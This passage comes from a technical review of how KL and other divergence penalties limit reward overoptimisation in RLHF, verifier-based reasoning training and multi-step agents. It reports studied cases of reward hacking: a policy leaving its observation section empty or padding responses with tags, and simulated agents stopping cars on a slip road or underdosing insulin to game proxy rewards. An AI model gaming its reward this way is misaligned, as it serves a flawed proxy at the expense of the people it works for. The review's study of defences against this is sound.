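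With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy would then choose whichever of B and C is worthless 96% of the time, and its true reward would be 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength gives a policy that chooses A 99% of the time and has a true reward of 0.50. A stronger KL penalty would also work in this example, since at β = 0.2 the policy chooses A 91% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which no β works well, and the KL method's shortfall shrinks only like 1/log n, while their method's shrinks like 1/√n.

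Their algorithm, χPO, makes a small change to DPO. Where DPO uses ln w to stand for a response's reward, χPO uses w + ln w, which amounts to applying both penalties. The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With β tuned to suit π*, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

√(C* / n),

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*. The policy thus ends up nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, including the reference. Earlier work had shown that the guarantees for KL-penalised methods depend on the worst-covered policy that training might choose.

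The theorem assumes that the labelled answers come from the reference, that people's choices follow the logistic formula used to train reward models, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the main benefit was robustness. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds.

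| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual settings, in the top row, the two are about equal. With a weak penalty, DPO collapses and χPO does not.

### A good policy 114 nats away

The KL divergence of a policy from its reference is at most ln C, where C is the coverage coefficient. A policy 114 nats from its reference therefore has a C of at least 10⁴⁹, which is too large for the chi-squared guarantee to be useful with any realistic amount of data. But in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that far from its reference and found that it performed no worse than one that stayed close.

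They made the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to answers the data do not clearly support. Starting with an ordinary reward model, they repeatedly drew 64 answers to a prompt from a supervised model and trained the reward model to lower the score of the best-scoring one relative to an answer from the reference. A second training term kept the reward model consistent with the human comparisons, so an answer could keep its high score only if lowering it would contradict the data. They then ran PPO on a 1-billion-parameter summariser, with and without a KL penalty, and used a 32-billion-parameter model to compare the results with human-written summaries.

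| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a much worse policy than the starting model, which won 25.6% of the time. The pessimistic reward model produced a good policy at a KL divergence of 114 nats, and adding the penalty made it worse. However, the extra distance added almost nothing to the win rate, since the ordinary method reached nearly the same rate at 9.2 nats. In direct comparisons, the distant policy did somewhat better than its rivals, winning between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time depending on the opponent. Much of the 114-nat shift was probably irrelevant to performance.

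Xu and colleagues' theory explains how such a policy can still be covered. The coefficient C treats each response separately, so a stock phrase that doesn't affect any reward model's score makes coverage look terrible. Xu and colleagues instead define coverage by how wrong a reward model could be. For each reward model that training could produce, they compare its error on the new policy's answers with its squared error on the labelled data, and take the worst case. If every reward model that fits the data also scores the new answers correctly, the policy is well covered, however large its KL divergence. This definition suits language models better because reward models do generalise, but it is hard to compute for a large network. Their theorem also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it applies to best-of-n policies rather than those that PPO produces.

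### Moving the trusted region with the policy

Instead of confining the policy, developers can update the reward model as the policy moves. The most direct way is to retrain the reward model on new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling new comparisons with earlier ones, but each reward model then takes more compute to train than the last.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to get the same benefit without new labels. After a stage of PPO, they retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The correct weight for a pair is the product of the two answers' ratios w. They also reset the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, since the retrained reward model should now be most accurate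 there.

The exact weights are of little use when the policy is far from its reference. With a coverage coefficient of C, n weighted pairs give about as much information as n/C² pairs of the policy's own answers. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs, which would be equivalent to about 28 at a coefficient of 100. They therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so the reward model learned from nearly the same data as it would have without weights.

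Even so, the method beat ordinary PPO on Reddit summaries. After three stages, an 8-billion-parameter gold model scored the 1-billion-parameter policy's summary above the human-written reference 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO. Policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters also improved, as did one trained and judged with GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. At a given KL divergence, the method's gold score was higher than PPO's at every penalty strength tested.

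Most of the gain probably came from moving the reference. In a separate comparison with one run per variant, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, and PPO with a moving reference but the original reward model won 67.5%. The full method won 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that PPO's built-in limit on each update led to less overoptimisation than a penalty on distance from the starting point. A moving reference limits the speed of change but not the total distance, and the method does not guarantee that the reward model remains accurate at the end.

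*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) similarly starts with a reward model trained on old comparisons and keeps adapting it to the policy's latest answers. True reward rose faster during PPO than with a fixed reward model, and the policy also did better on a separate evaluation set.

### Can a model be trusted to estimate its own coverage?

All the methods that avoid new labels depend on a model's estimate of where the reward is reliable, and that estimate may be least accurate for strange outputs, where it matters most. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes agents trained on a reward learned from preferences, with a penalty for behaviour unlike the reward model's training data. A separate network, trained in advance and then frozen, estimated this difference. The penalty did not help at any strength tested.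 The agents apparently learned to exploit the estimate as well, and their performance got worse.

The support rule of Dai and colleagues is less exposed to this failure. The older method subtracted the network's estimate from the reward, so an agent could increase its reward by lowering the estimate. Under the support rule, an estimate can only lower a token's value or leave it unchanged, so when the network wrongly labels a token as supported, the policy has the same incentive as in ordinary PPO. The rule worked at thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and gold reward improved more slowly at one in 1,000 and one in 10 million.

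A larger weakness is that the rule judges tokens one at a time. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in 5,000, passes, although the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁰ and resembles nothing in the data. The rule may also miss repetition after flagging the start of a loop, because a language model tends to predict more repeats once several have appeared, much as Mixtral came to predict silence from the silent teacher.

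The agreement figures of 75.91% and 58.10% come from ordinary PPO runs, which did not reward the policy for passing the support test. Once training favours answers that pass, the ones the policy finds may be less reliable than supported answers in general. Gold reward kept rising in the runs that used the rule, which suggests that this did not happen with a 7-billion-parameter policy and short training. A stronger policy trained for longer would search more thoroughly. Fresh human comparisons are the best check, because they test the reward model on the policy's own answers.

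## Is a KL limit needed when answers can be checked?

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, but responses to some tasks can be checked automatically. A mathematics problem has a known answer and a coding task can come with tests, so a verifier (an automatic check that serves as the reward) can score every response a policy produces during training. Many developers who train on such rewards drop the KL penalty. The evidence mostly supports this choice where correct answers are the only goal, although a penalty sometimes keeps training from breaking down. The penalty alone doesn't determine how far a policy moves, since an unpenalised run may stay close to its reference and a weakly penalised one may end up far from it.

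### What a verifier changes

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a typical set-up. The policy writes out its reasoning and then a final answer to a mathematics problem. A rule returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. Answers such as (a + √b)/c are hard to check by program, so the researchers had a language model rewrite those problems to ask for a + b + c. This gave them 17,000 problems with whole-number answers.

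A learned reward goes wrong mainly on answers unlike its training data. A rule that checks answers has no training data, so it is as accurate on a solution that the reference would write once in a million tries as on a common one. It also returns only two values, so it can't make the enormous errors that cause the failure described in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true reward is whether the answer is correct, and the rule checks this without mistakes, then moving further from the reference to get more reward can only improve the policy.

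Checking answers still leaves some errors in the reward, because a policy can reach the right number by bad reasoning and some verifiers accept wrong answers. *DAPO* also reports the opposite error, in which responses with sound reasoning scored −1 because they ran past a length limit and were cut off. Leaving all cut-off responses out of the updates raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, from 30% to 36%. A KL penalty could not have corrected this error and could only have weakened the policy's response to it.

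The rule also ignores everything except the answer. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma3-1B with a reward that depended only on whether its answers were correct. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 22.6% to 31.8%, and its average response grew from 1,097 to 1,866 tokens. If brevity or clarity also matters, the verifier measures only part of the true reward.

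### Dropping the penalty

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. For each problem, the policy writes a group of responses, 16 in *DAPO*. GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, and 4 of 16 are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct response gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of a response's tokens in proportion to these normalised rewards.

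GRPO has both a KL penalty and a clip, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, usually 20%, from its value under the policy that wrote the response. DAPO keeps the clip and drops the penalty. The DAPO paper argues that chat training aims to align a model without taking it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning long reasoning can diverge a great deal, so the penalty is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty would get in the way, but it does not show that the divergence is harmless.

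DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024 starting from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that scored close to 0%. DeepSeek's method had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps. The researchers added five changes to plain GRPO one at a time, which raised the score from 30% to 50%, but none of those changes was removing the KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can do very well without the penalty, but it doesn't show that removing it helped.

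The clip limits how fast a policy moves but doesn't limit the total distance. With a 20% clip, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round of sampling and training. At that pace it would reach 0.9 after 25 rounds. DAPO widens the upward clip to 28% because the tighter clip held back rare tokens that might lead to new solutions. With the wider clip, the same rise would take 19 rounds. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) instead penalises change from the policy that generated the responses. Like the moving reference of Ackermann and colleagues, this penalty doesn't limit the total distance.

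Recipes from 2026 differ on whether to keep a KL penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removes it, partly to save the memory and computation of keeping a second copy of the model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero after finding that a penalty did not improve results, even though other models supplied its rewards. Its best policies came after only 100 to 200 training steps, and stopping that early also limits distance from the reference. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps a penalty on every token and raised a strong 14-billion-parameter model from 61.2% to 66.0% on AIME 2025. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) also keeps one, unlike the recent recipes that Lambert lists.

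### Runs with and without a penalty

Han and colleagues tested this directly by training Qwen3-1.7B both with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and with no KL penalty. They did this for plain GRPO, a version that also rewards short answers, and their own version, which adds a reward for responses that are much more predictable when the question is known. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The model scored 41.5% before this training.

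| Method | β = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| GRPO with a reward for short answers | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| GRPO with the self-aligned reward | 54.1% | 53.3% |

Every difference is below one point, compared with a gain of about 12 points from training. Plain GRPO without the penalty solved about three fewer of the 933 competition problems. The small effect is not surprising, because a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and, at β = 0.001, a shift of 10 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01. The experiment therefore compares a barely constrained policy with an unconstrained one. Han and colleagues infer that their unpenalised runs did not diverge much from the base model, but they measured accuracy, not KL divergence, and the accuracies would look the same if both policies had moved a long way.

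Stronger penalties do have visible effects. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a KL penalty with β = 0.04 delayed collapse in mathematics training with GRPO, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts instead. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the penalty restricting exploration and keeping the policy too close to the base model.

In one case, a tiny KL penalty seems to have been essential. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. A rule scored the answers, and some runs added a reward for following a set format. Training collapsed and the format reward fell when there was no KL penalty, but not when β was 0.0001. The benchmark score of the best 2-billion-parameter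 policy rose from 23.3 to 35.4, slightly above GPT-4o's 34.0.

At a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the objective by only 0.001, so the penalty cannot have worked by outweighing the reward. GRPO's normalisation may explain it. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, each one's normalised reward is zero, and the group contributes no reward gradient. If a policy has broken down so badly that every response fails, only the penalty still changes it, and even a tiny penalty moves it back towards the reference. Liao and colleagues did not test this and suggest only that the cause may lie in the nature of their task. This coefficient, their standard setting, did not prevent cheating either. The policy learned to leave the observation part of its response empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded responses with extra tags.

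A KL penalty can also cause a collapse. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of adding the penalty to mathematics training. They estimated each token's contribution to the KL divergence with one of two formulas, then either subtracted the estimate from the reward or put it directly into the training loss.

| Estimate for each token | In the reward | In the loss |
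|---|---|---|
| ln(π/π0) | stable | unstable |
| π0/π − 1 − ln(π0/π) | collapse | stable |

Only the top-left combination, ln(π/π0) in the reward, pushes the policy in the correct direction on average. Putting ln(π/π0) in the loss gives a push that averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. The other formula has the same average as ln(π/π0) but is never negative, so in the reward it can penalize tokens that should earn a bonus. If the reference is ten times as likely as the policy to produce some token, the correct estimate is −2.3, a bonus for producing it. The other formula gives +6.7, a penalty that drives the policy further from the reference. GRPO uses this formula in the loss, which was stable but gives the weakened push that Liu and colleagues described.

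The correct combination also led to better scores in mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology. Whether a paper reports that a penalty helped or hurt therefore depends partly on how its code implements the penalty, and two papers with the same β may have constrained their policies to quite different degrees. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, where an outdated copy of the policy generates the responses.

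### When nothing checks the answer

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tried to extend reasoning training to tasks without a verifier by rewarding a policy's reasoning according to how probable it made a reference answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, this worked about as well as a verifier. On proofs and general instructions, the reasoning nearly disappeared. For proofs, Llama's average reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to about 5, which is the length of the formatting alone.

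A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning from shrinking, but performance got worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the reference answer tended to be less probable on questions with longer reasoning, so shortening the reasoning was an easy way to earn reward.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence is riskier. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), policies trained this way on programming problems collapsed, usually into very short responses. A penalty of 0.005 slowed but did not prevent the collapse in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and final accuracy barely improved.

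Developers may also want a KL penalty to protect skills that the reward does not test. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained without one got better at chat but worse at mathematics. But *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) found that mixing in further training on ordinary data preserved general knowledge better than any KL penalty it tested.

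### The reference filtered to correct answers

Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that is always correct earns exactly 1. A policy that repeats a single memorised solution therefore scores the same as one that gives every correct solution the reference can produce, and without a KL penalty the objective favours neither.

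Among the policies that are always correct, the closest to the reference is the reference filtered to correct answers. It discards every wrong response and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the reference answers correctly. As with the hard mathematics problem earlier, the filtered reference is −ln p nats from the original. For any other policy that is always correct,

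KL(π‖π0) = −ln p + KL(π‖filtered reference).

The second term is never negative, so the minimum is −ln p. One can also sample from this policy without training by drawing responses from the reference until the verifier accepts one, which takes 1/p draws on average.

Harder problems therefore require larger shifts. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Dymetman uses this to convert β into a target success rate. The table gives the results for several pass rates.

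| Reference's pass rate | KL if always correct (nats) | KL if correct 90% of the time (nats) | β that gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 0.06 |

One β cannot suit problems of every difficulty. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which derives the same result for image generators, points out that the shift in log odds is 1/β on every prompt. At β = 0.25, the success rate rises from 50% to 98% on an easy problem and from 10% to 86% on a harder one, but only from 0.1% to 5% on the hardest. A penalty strong enough to matter therefore sacrifices the most success on hard problems, which are usually the reason for the training. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate, estimate p by running the verifier on samples from the reference, and calculate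 β from the two.

Developers use coefficients far smaller than those in the table. At β = 0.001, the ideal policy is practically indistinguishable from the filtered reference. Even at β = 0.04, its odds of a correct answer are about 70 billion times the reference's, so in theory the penalty should hardly reduce accuracy. The penalty did reduce accuracy in *PrAg-PO*, which suggests that it mainly slowed learning and that training stopped well short of the ideal policy. GRPO's normalised rewards and imperfect penalty may also have contributed.

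### Why a small penalty may not preserve variety

In theory, then, a very small β gives a policy that is always correct and keeps all the reference's correct solutions. Dymetman argues that real training tends not to reach this policy, the filtered reference. A network may be unable to represent it exactly, since it would have to adjust its choices at every point where a solution could branch. Always writing one correct solution is much easier. As β shrinks, the objective gives more weight to small differences in success rate, so a policy that is 98% correct with little variety scores higher than one that is 93% correct and close to the filtered reference.

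A small example shows the effect. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its last token equals its first. The reference is correct 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot copy the first token into third place, but it can repeat one token three times. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered reference gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. A different policy with the same limited memory could have come much closer to the filtered reference.

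Collapse also occurred when the policy could represent the filtered reference, if training started from the reference with a small β. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and the experiment had only 27 possible sequences, far fewer than a language model can produce. The prediction does fit the loss of variety that several groups have observed in reasoning models. In this collapse, unlike the one Liao and colleagues saw, the reward stays high while variety falls.

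Dymetman's remedy is to reverse the divergence. A language model always leaves some probability on wrong answers, so its KL divergence from the filtered reference is infinite. The reverse divergence, from the filtered reference to the policy, is finite and grows when the policy drops correct solutions. This may be part of why *The Choice of Divergence* found that penalising KL(π0‖π) improved accuracy over several tries.

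### How far do reasoning models move?

Neither Han and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report the KL divergence of their policies from the base model, and *DAPO* instead tracks accuracy, the randomness of the policy's choices and response length. However, a change in success rate implies a minimum KL divergence. In one run by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, training with a verifier raised the success rate of Qwen's sampled answers on a standard set of mathematics problems from 16.6% to 55.4%. That change requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.39 nats.

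This run had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but a correct answer earned a reward of 100, so each nat of KL subtracted a hundred-thousandth of that reward. The penalty put almost no limit on how far the policy could move from its reference, and the accuracy gain required very little movement.

The actual distance was probably much greater than 0.39 nats, because the average reasoning also doubled in length, from 222 to 452 tokens. Small changes of style add up quickly in long responses. *DAPO* allowed up to 20,480 tokens, and at that length an average of 0.02 nats per token would add up to about 400 nats. Loss of variety can also add hundreds of nats. In an earlier example, always giving the same 1,000-token answer put a policy 223 nats from its reference. By contrast, if the reference solved the problem once in 1,000 tries, a policy could be correct every time at a distance of only 6.9 nats.

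When the reference's pass rate p on a problem is known, a developer can compare the measured KL divergence with −ln p, the minimum needed to always answer correctly. Any divergence beyond that minimum has not made the answers more correct, and the developer would want to know what it consists of.

### Does training find answers the reference could not?

Language models give almost any text some probability, so the important question is whether training lets the policy solve problems that the reference would not solve in any realistic number of tries.

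Dymetman cites experiments by Yue and colleagues (2025) and others that suggest training with a verifier often concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had. After training, the chance of solving a problem in one try went up, but the chance of solving it at least once in many tries went down, sometimes below the base model's. For example, a base model that solves each problem in a set 2% of the time would solve about 99% of them at least once in 256 tries. If training leaves a policy that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, its score is 60% however many tries it gets.

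These results are good evidence that training reduces variety, but weaker evidence of a limit on what it can find. A problem that the base model solves once in a million tries looks unsolvable in 256 tries, so a policy that learned to solve it every time would count as having a new ability. Its KL divergence from the base model on that problem would be at least 13.8 nats, which is not large for a long response.

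The practical obstacle is finding a first correct response. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, and the policy learns nothing about that problem from a group with no correct response. DAPO discards groups that are all wrong or all correct and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. This was the last of the five changes and raised the score from 42% to 50%.

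Training on easier problems may help with the hard ones. If a solution needs ten steps and the reference takes each correct step one time in ten, it will produce the whole solution once in 10 billion tries, too rarely to find by sampling. A policy that always wrote this solution would be 23 nats from the reference. If easier problems reward the same steps and raise the probability of each to one half, the policy will write the full solution about once in 1,000 tries, often enough for the verifier to reinforce it directly. A tight KL limit would prevent this, because the policy has to move far from its reference before it earns its first reward on the hard problem.

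## What happens when an agent acts over many steps?

A chat model or a reasoning model usually gives one response and gets one reward. An agent, such as a driving system or an automatic insulin pump, takes thousands of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A policy can therefore choose almost the same action as its reference at every step and still end up in a very different situation. The KL divergence between their action choices may not reflect this difference, so some researchers compare the situations that the two policies reach instead.

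### Small changes that add up

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward is higher when treatment is cheaper, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step saves money and takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy. But the shortfall builds up, and the patient's blood sugar drifts to levels that would rarely occur under the reference policy.

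A small KL divergence at each step can lead to a much larger one between the states that two policies reach. Suppose a patient's doses vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the body carries 99% of any shortfall over to the next step. The reference policy gives the right dose on average, and a new policy gives 0.1 units less. The KL divergence between their doses is only 0.005 nats per step, but under the new policy the patient's accumulated shortfall settles at an average of 10 units, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of accumulated shortfall is then 1 nat, about 200 times the figure for a single dose.

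An agent can also do harm by leaving out an action. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an agent that earns nothing until it takes a particular action, and then earns 1 at every step. If the reference takes that action in 1% of steps, it averages about 0.9 per step over a run of 1,000 steps. A policy that never takes it earns nothing, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats per step. They prove that, however small the average divergence between action choices, in some environments a policy that close to the reference can fall short of the reference's reward by nearly the whole possible range, while the best policy there is arbitrarily far from the reference.

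Adding up the KL over all the steps, instead of averaging it, avoids the first problem. The sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the distributions of states that the two policies reach. But the sum also counts changes that don't affect where the agent ends up. If a delivery robot can go round a block either way and the reference chooses at random, a policy that always goes left adds 0.69 nats per trip. After 100 trips the sum is 69 nats, even though the robot has made the same deliveries as it would have under the reference.

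### Comparing the states an agent reaches

The occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that an agent meets over a whole run. For a state s and an action a, it is

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[Σ_t γᵗ · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure add up to 1.

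An agent's average discounted reward is the sum of μ_π(s,a) · R(s,a) over all states and actions, so the occupancy measure μ_π determines the average under any reward function, including a true reward that nobody has written down. For rewards between 0 and 1, the averages of two policies differ by at most the total absolute difference between their occupancy measures.

A realistic simulator has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference with a second network, a discriminator. It learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference's. If perfectly trained, it outputs the log of the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference visit each state-action pair. During training, they collect runs from both policies, update the discriminator, reduce the proxy reward by a penalty based on the discriminator's output, and update the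 policy with PPO. If the discriminator receives only states, the penalty ignores changes in action that lead to the same states.

For a chat model, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token, so the usual KL penalty already limits the divergence between occupancy measures. In most other environments, different sequences of actions can lead to the same state, so the two quantities can differ.

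### A lower bound on true improvement

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Each gain is the increase in average reward from the reference to the new policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward over the states and actions the reference visits. The correlation between proxy and true reward over those same states and actions is r. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is χ². It equals C − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues, computed here over states and actions instead of responses.

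The proof resembles the earlier argument about coverage. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, the proxy equals r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under the new policy, the average of that error is at most √χ². The square root in the theorem is therefore the most that the error could have added to the proxy gain. Subtracting it from the proxy gain and dividing by r converts the result into units of true reward.

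Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy's proxy gain is 3.6. If χ² is 16, proxy error could account for at most 2.4 of the gain, so the true gain is at least 1.5. If χ² is 36, error could account for all 3.6, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. If the proxy is perfect, r is 1, the square-root term is zero, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how far the policy is from its reference.

The theorem doesn't assume that the reference performs well. It does require that r is positive and that the new policy visits only states and actions the reference sometimes visits, since χ² is infinite if it visits others. As in the earlier coverage bound, the errors need only a finite variance.

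The theorem can also cover policies very far from the reference. Suppose the true reward is 1 in good states and 0 elsewhere, and a policy visits only the good states, in the same proportions as the reference does. The theorem then guarantees a share of the policy's true gain equal to 1 − √(1 − r²)/r. That is 86% for r = 0.99, 52% for 0.9, 25% for 0.8, and nothing below about 0.71. The share is the same whether the reference spends a tenth or a thousandth of its time in good states, so in this example it depends on the proxy's accuracy and not on the policy's distance from the reference.

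However, a high r is harder to achieve when good states are rare. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 1 − ε if the proxy's mean squared error under the reference is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. If the reference is in a good state one step in 1,000, that variance is about 0.001, so the bound guarantees an r of 0.99 only if the mean squared error is at most about 0.00001.

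They also prove that no penalty on action choices can give a similar guarantee, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. In the proof's example, the reference leaves a good state for a bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step and can't return. The new policy doubles that probability. With γ = 0.999, the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 nats per step, but the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third. As γ approaches 1, the KL shrinks to zero, but the drop in that share does not.

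### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in four simulated environments and on a chat model. In each simulation, an unconstrained agent exploits the proxy.

- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The agent stops a car on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway can keep moving fast.
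- In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In the glucose simulator, the agent doses insulin, and the proxy is the cost of treatment.
- In a small grid world, the agent waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays it for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

The traffic reference policy learned to imitate a standard model of human driving, the pandemic one a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and the glucose one an existing dosing controller. The grid world's reference policy was trained on the true reward and took a random action 10% of the time.

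The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.64 | −599.02 | −73.4 | −47.5 | −43.41 |
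| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent performed far worse than its reference. Penalising action choices prevented this but barely improved on the reference in the pandemic and glucose simulators. Penalising occupancy improved on the reference in every setting. On the chat model, where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, the best chi-squared penalty gave a gold reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81.

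These are best cases, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. For real use, they suggest picking the strength at which the divergence drops most sharply as the penalty increases. With a KL penalty on occupancy, policies chosen by this rule beat the reference in traffic, pandemic and the grid world. In the glucose simulator, the rule gave −158.7 thousand with states alone and −181.6 thousand with states and actions, both more than twice as bad as the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the rule's results as close to the best ones, but a designer who followed it in the glucose simulator would have harmed the patient.

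KL divergence between occupancy measures was also a better warning sign than KL divergence between action choices. The researchers split each training run into ten segments and tested how well each kind of KL identified segments in which the agent had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, occupancy KL scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in the four simulators. Action KL scored 0.79 for glucose, 0.82 for pandemic, 0.89 for the grid world and 0.98 for traffic.

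### Good policies that the penalties did not reach

The policies trained on the true reward show that better behaviour was possible in three of the four simulators. The best occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of their improvement over the reference in traffic and glucose, but only 21% in the pandemic simulator. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered there once it was strong enough. With a KL penalty on states, seven strengths spanning a factor of 100 all gave scores between −10.2 and −11.1, while a penalty half as strong as the weakest of these gave −58.1.

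Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how far the policies trained on the true reward were from the reference. The pandemic gap therefore shows that a much better policy exists, but not that it is far from the reference. The penalty also may not be the main obstacle to reaching that policy. The proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so an agent trained on it has no incentive to lift restrictions for that reason, however far it moves from the reference.

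One result suggests that the penalties were too restrictive. When the researchers trained the pandemic agent with no penalty and kept the version with the highest true reward, it scored −9.18, better than any penalised policy. But scores varied widely across seeds, and choosing the stopping point this way requires knowing the true reward.

In the grid world, the penalised policy scored 9.17 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54, the reverse of the usual order. Training on the true reward evidently didn't find the best policy. The penalty may have helped by steering the agent towards the tomatoes that the reference already watered, but the researchers did not test this.

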